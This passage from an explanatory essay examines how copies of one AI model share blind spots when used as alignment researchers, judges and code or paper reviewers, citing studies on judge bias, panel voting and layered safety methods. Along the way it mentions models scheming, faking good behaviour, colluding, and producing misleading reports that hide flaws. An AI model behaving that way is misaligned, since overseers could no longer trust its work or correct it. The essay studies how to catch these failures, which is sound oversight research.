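Human researchers share biases too. The ten-paper calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the papers, and ten human groups trained in the same field could easily share the assumption. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and list the shared biases of human reviewers as a separate source of correlated error. They claim that copies of a model add another source.

Nobody has compared how often human alignment researchers and copies of a model make the same mistake about the same evidence, so it is an open question whether the addition is large. Carlsmith points out that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is any good. This disagreement makes it hard to say what expert-level research would look like, but it also gives people one clear advantage over copies, because somebody is likely to attack a popular assumption. Copies would have to be prompted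 to do that, and even then they might not do it well.

Another reply, suggested by Anthropic's researchers, is that copies lacking an experienced scientist's sense of what will work can compensate by trying far more ideas. Suppose one in ten of a good scientist's ideas works, but only one in a hundred of a copy's. If a reliable score shows which ideas work, a copy that tests ten times as many finds as many good ones.

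Without such a score, the extra failures become a problem. Suppose reviewers accept every good idea and 5% of the bad ones. From the scientist's ten ideas they accept one good idea and, on average, 0.45 bad ones, so 69% of what they accept is good. From the copy's hundred they accept one good idea and about five bad ones, so only 17% is good. Proposing more ideas can therefore make up for poor judgement about what to propose only if someone can still reliably tell which ideas to accept.

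The effort needed to check results also matters. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the copies' methods took far less time than inventing them would have, while Owen and Bye had to check every result because the reports were misleading. Both are probably right about their own experiments. It is easier to confirm a real improvement when the method transfers to new data than to spot a false one when the report hides its flaws.

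### Starting with what can be measured

Carlsmith proposes automating alignment research in order of how easy it is to check, easiest first. In some research, success means improving a number, as in the weak-to-strong experiment. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which people have to interpret experiments but can test their interpretations with further experiments. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating both kinds, partly because companies that want AI to do biology or physics will have to solve the same evaluation problems.

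The hardest part of alignment research to automate is conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers to worry about or whether a safety plan makes sense. People can only approach these questions by thinking and arguing, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith proposes first using many automated researchers on experimental work to find out which methods of checking AI judgement can be trusted. Some of those methods might then make it safe to automate conceptual research too.

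This seems a sensible order, and both Anthropic studies fit it. But conceptual questions also arise in experimental work. A copy that tests a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous answer. Carlsmith also accepts that any safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. The hope is that people can do this themselves for the first alignment MVP, without much help from AI.

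Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that people would get it right, but their argument also suggests a good use for the copies. If the assumption behind the ten papers makes testable predictions, a developer can have copies try to refute it. If the assumption survives and confidence in it rises from 90% to 99%, the chance that the model is scheming would fall from about 9% to 1.1%. Another ninety papers that took the assumption for granted would lower that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

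## Ensembles of models as judges and reviewers

AI agents can produce more research and code than people have time to read, so companies use language models to check it. A judge model receives a question, one or more answers and instructions. It marks an answer right or wrong, gives it a score or picks the better of two. Developers use these verdicts to compare models and choose training data. A reviewer model checks a longer document or a program and lists the problems it finds.

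Without an answer key, a judge has to rely on what it learned in training. If it learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will pass an answer with that mistake, and a second judge that learned the same error will confirm the verdict.

### Three reviewers who each miss 10%

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of errors, and one objection is enough to stop a piece of work. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of errors (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three, compared with 10% if they always miss the same errors. Copies of one model probably fall in between. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5% of errors get past the group, whether it has three reviewers or thirty.

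Letting any one reviewer stop the work also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of sound work, the three together stop 27% of it. A majority vote would reduce that to 2.8%, but it would let through 2.8% of errors instead of 0.1%.

### Judges favour answers like their own

Goel and colleagues, who designed the CAPA similarity score, tested whether judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. They had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions in their own words, and nine judge models marked the answers without an answer key. The 39 models also took the questions as a multiple-choice test, which measured their accuracy and their similarity to each judge.

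Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice test, by 51% to 41%.

Accurate models merit higher scores and also tend to resemble a good judge, which explains some of the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, and they were higher for the smaller judges. The experiment can't show whether the judges preferred familiar styles of answer or made the same mistakes as the models.

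In their study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of shared mistakes by using each judge's own multiple-choice answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

For example, suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and no others. Both get the remaining 20 wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to 12 of those, the judge gives the model a score of 72 instead of 60. Now suppose a stronger model gets the judge's 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks those 10 wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer to 6 of the last 10 questions, the judge marks those 6 right, so the stronger model scores 86 instead of 90. A model related to the judge would repeat more of its mistakes and gain more.

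These judges never read an argument that might have changed their verdicts, so the effect may be smaller in practice. It's still a problem for a developer who uses today's best model to grade its successor, because the successor can lose marks on the questions where it has improved.

### Learning from a different supervisor

Differences between models also help when one model trains another, as in the weak-to-strong problem that Anthropic gave its nine copies. Goel and colleagues had weak models supervise strong ones in 12 pairings on 15 language tasks. The strong model improved more on tasks where its answers were less like its supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

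The strong models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while their supervisors, which had already trained on the tasks, averaged 79.2%. The strong models probably gained some knowledge that only the supervisors had. Goel and colleagues looked at test questions that the supervisor got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. When the strong model had trained on the supervisor's labels instead, it got 42% of these questions right, though some answers may have been lucky guesses. A supervisor with the same gaps as the strong model couldn't have supplied this knowledge.

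### Panels of judges

Developers often use several models from different companies as judges and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each of the 1,000 questions, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

The nine judges had an effective number of 2.2. They were unanimous on 319 questions, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But an operator can't tell which judge is best without some questions whose answers are already known. The panel did beat the average judge, which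 was right about 67.5% of the time on the first set.

Using different companies' models didn't make the judges' errors independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any two judges. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number fell to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Kohli estimates that comparable human panels have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the model judges. This comparison favours people, because their majority defines the right answer, so a misconception that most of them share can't count as an error. But ambiguous questions explain only a little of the model judges' similarity. Their effective number was still only 2.7 on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

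Copies of one judge can be even more alike. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 among copies of MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.95, five judges are equivalent to 1.04 independent judges. The accuracy of one small Qwen3 judge rose only from 46.3% to 48.2% when five copies voted, but this is a poor test of voting because the judge was wrong more than half the time.

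Panels of stronger judges also gained little. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. Judges who debated never did better as a group than the strongest participant. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 answers that another kind of judge had graded incorrectly with high confidence. The median verdict of three language models repeated the mistake on 82. However, when four judges all disagree with the answer key, someone should also check the key, because it may be wrong.

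*LLMs as a Jury* (2026), however, reports that panels of three or four models from different families picked correct answers more reliably than programs specially trained to score answers. A split vote was also a useful sign that the answer might be wrong. Kohli's results also show this, with the panel right on 90.9% of the questions when it was unanimous and 63.1% when it wasn't.

### Can a model review its own work?

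A copy of the model that wrote the work can still be a useful reviewer, because it's often easier to notice a mistake than to avoid it. A programmer who forgets that a list might be empty may spot the problem when rereading the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models solved 116 programming problems and reviewed the solutions. The reviewer couldn't run the programs and had to return each one either unchanged or corrected. The table shows how many of the final programs passed the tests.

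| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 failed 33 problems without a review. When it reviewed its own programs, it repaired 21 of those and broke 6 that had worked, although some of the repairs may just show the benefit of a second attempt. When it reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. Claude repaired GPT-5.5's programs very well, but the result was slightly worse than when Claude wrote the programs alone, and cost almost twice as much. In this experiment, the reviewer's skill mattered more than whether it was a different model from the author.

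A second opinion is safer when reviewers only list problems, because they can't break anything. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and talks written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh copies of Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by a fresh copy and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4%, not significantly fewer than the mixed pair, so the mixed pair may have found more than the Opus pair only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer.

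The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by keywords, and although the documents were in Korean, 20 of the 30 Claude reviews used for the main comparison were in English.

### What a fresh copy can and can't see

A copy that reviews its work in the same session can still read the reasoning that led to its mistakes. Song had earlier tested whether a new session helps in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), using a score that combines how many errors a reviewer finds with how many of its findings are right. A fresh copy scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the fresh copy's small advantage over that could have been chance.

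A fresh copy also can't know what the author left out. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 software designs and wrote a conversation that might have led to each design. When a design omitted a decision made in the conversation, a fresh copy noticed 62.4% of the time with the document alone and 94.8% of the time when it could also read the conversation. An operator could use a reviewer that sees only the document to test whether a newcomer can understand the design, and one that also reads the conversation to check that nothing is missing.

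### People and models notice different things

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and three AI reviewers. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2 made more factual mistakes than the best human reviewer, but its correct criticisms were more often important. The researchers limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, which may have raised their scores by making them leave out minor points.

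Two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, and two human reviewers only about 3%. Editors usually choose reviewers with different expertise, so three people with the same training might overlap more. Together, the three AI reviewers made 46% of the criticisms that people made, and 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were new. Replacing one of three human reviewers with a model could therefore add criticisms that people would miss, but replacing all three would lose about half of the human criticisms.

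Models do much worse at judging what a project needs. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined changes to the instruction files that programmers write for AI agents. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 valid concerns, such as missing or unjustified rules. Three AI reviewing tools found 3.9%, 3.2% and 1.3% of these concerns, and 6.9% together. Only three concerns were found by all three, so the tools found mostly different concerns but were still nearly useless for this purpose. The comparison doesn't count valid points that the tools raised and people missed, but it shows that low overlap between reviewers helps little when each one finds very few of the problems.

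### When layers of safety fail together

Using reviewers is an example of defence in depth, a strategy that places several imperfect protections between a hazard and an accident. Safety engineers often picture the protections as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes line up. Dung and Mai apply this idea to AI safety methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together.

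Dung and Mai compared seven methods under seven conditions that might make them fail. The table covers five of the methods. Two of these train a model on ratings from people or from another AI. Weak-to-strong training teaches a stronger model using a weaker model's labels. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. "At risk" means the method has a real chance of failing under that condition.

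| Condition | Human ratings | AI ratings | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay much for safety | Holds | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Holds |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | At risk | At risk | At risk | Holds | At risk |
| AIs collude with each other | Holds | At risk | At risk | At risk | Holds |
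| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Holds |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Holds |
| Good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk |

The first three methods share almost all their weaknesses, so using all three adds much less protection than using three unrelated methods would. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, since at least one of the two works under six of the seven conditions. But there is no condition under which both clearly work, so the combination mostly provides a single layer of protection.

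The other two methods are Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world without pursuing goals, and iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AIs. Dung and Mai consider these methods the least vulnerable but also very expensive. They call their analysis exploratory, and it isn't always consistent. They rate iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their summary table, but write elsewhere that it may be prone to both.

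A fairly unreliable layer can be valuable if it doesn't share the others' weakness. Suppose there is a 5% chance that models learn to fake good behaviour, in which case three layers all fail. Otherwise, each layer independently fails 1% of the time. Overall, all three fail together about 5% of the time. Replacing one with a layer that fails 30% of the time, whether or not the models are faking, reduces this to 1.5%.

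### Testing the reviewers

An operator can test whether reviewers miss the same errors by giving them work with known errors. Suppose reviewer A finds 80 of 100 planted errors, B finds 78 and C finds 65. If A and B together find 84, while A and C together find 93, C is the better partner for A, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a model to plant errors in research papers, then tested whether AI reviewers could find them. The best reviewer found 71.6% of the errors, and six different models together found 83.3%. The researchers warn that a model may plant the kinds of errors that models readily notice. Real mistakes that people discovered after an earlier review would make a harder test.

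Operators should also read what reviewers write, because a reviewer can describe an error and still approve the work. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 approved 28 faulty program changes at one setting and described the fault in 16 of those reviews. Clearer instructions about what to reject might fix this, but they would do little for a reviewer that missed the fault.

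A judge with known error rates can still give useful totals. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.4 decide which of 65,704 pairs of criticisms made the same point. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs (its sensitivity) and 96.8% of the different ones (its specificity). The researchers corrected its totals with the formula

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

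If the judge labels 10% of pairs as matches, the corrected share is 0.068/0.839, or 8.1%. The correction is less reliable when matches are rare. If only 3% of pairs really match, the judge will label 5.7% as matches, and more than half of those labels will be wrong. The judge may also make different mistakes on human and AI writing, which is a good reason to calibrate it separately for each model it grades, as recommended in the study of correlated errors.

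Reports of a panel's verdict should include how much the judges' errors overlap. Kohli suggests caution when the effective number of judges is less than half the actual number. This rule is too lenient for small panels, since two identical judges have an effective number of 1, so they pass. A high effective number can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key for 20% of their test pairs, choosing pairs where judges who tended to favour an answer because of its position had chosen the wrong one. The panel's majority was then wrong more often, but its effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Operators therefore need to check accuracy as well as overlap.

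It also matters whether each vote or each question counts as one piece of evidence. Ten judges who compare two systems on 100 questions cast 1,000 votes, but there are still only 100 questions. On one type of question, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference between two sets of answers in 79% of samples when they treated every vote as independent, and in 52% when they counted each question once.

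Tests that don't depend on a model's opinion are the best protection against a shared blind spot. Running a program can reveal a mistake that every reviewer missed, if the tests cover it. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends combining AI judges with human review and rule-based checks, and treating unanimous verdicts on ambiguous questions as a possible warning. Unanimous verdicts are usually more accurate than split ones, so sending all of them to people would waste time. But an operator who sends people only the split verdicts will never discover errors all the judges share. Having people check a random sample of unanimous verdicts avoids both problems. In Kohli's experiment, a sample of 50 unanimous verdicts would have contained four or five mistakes on average.
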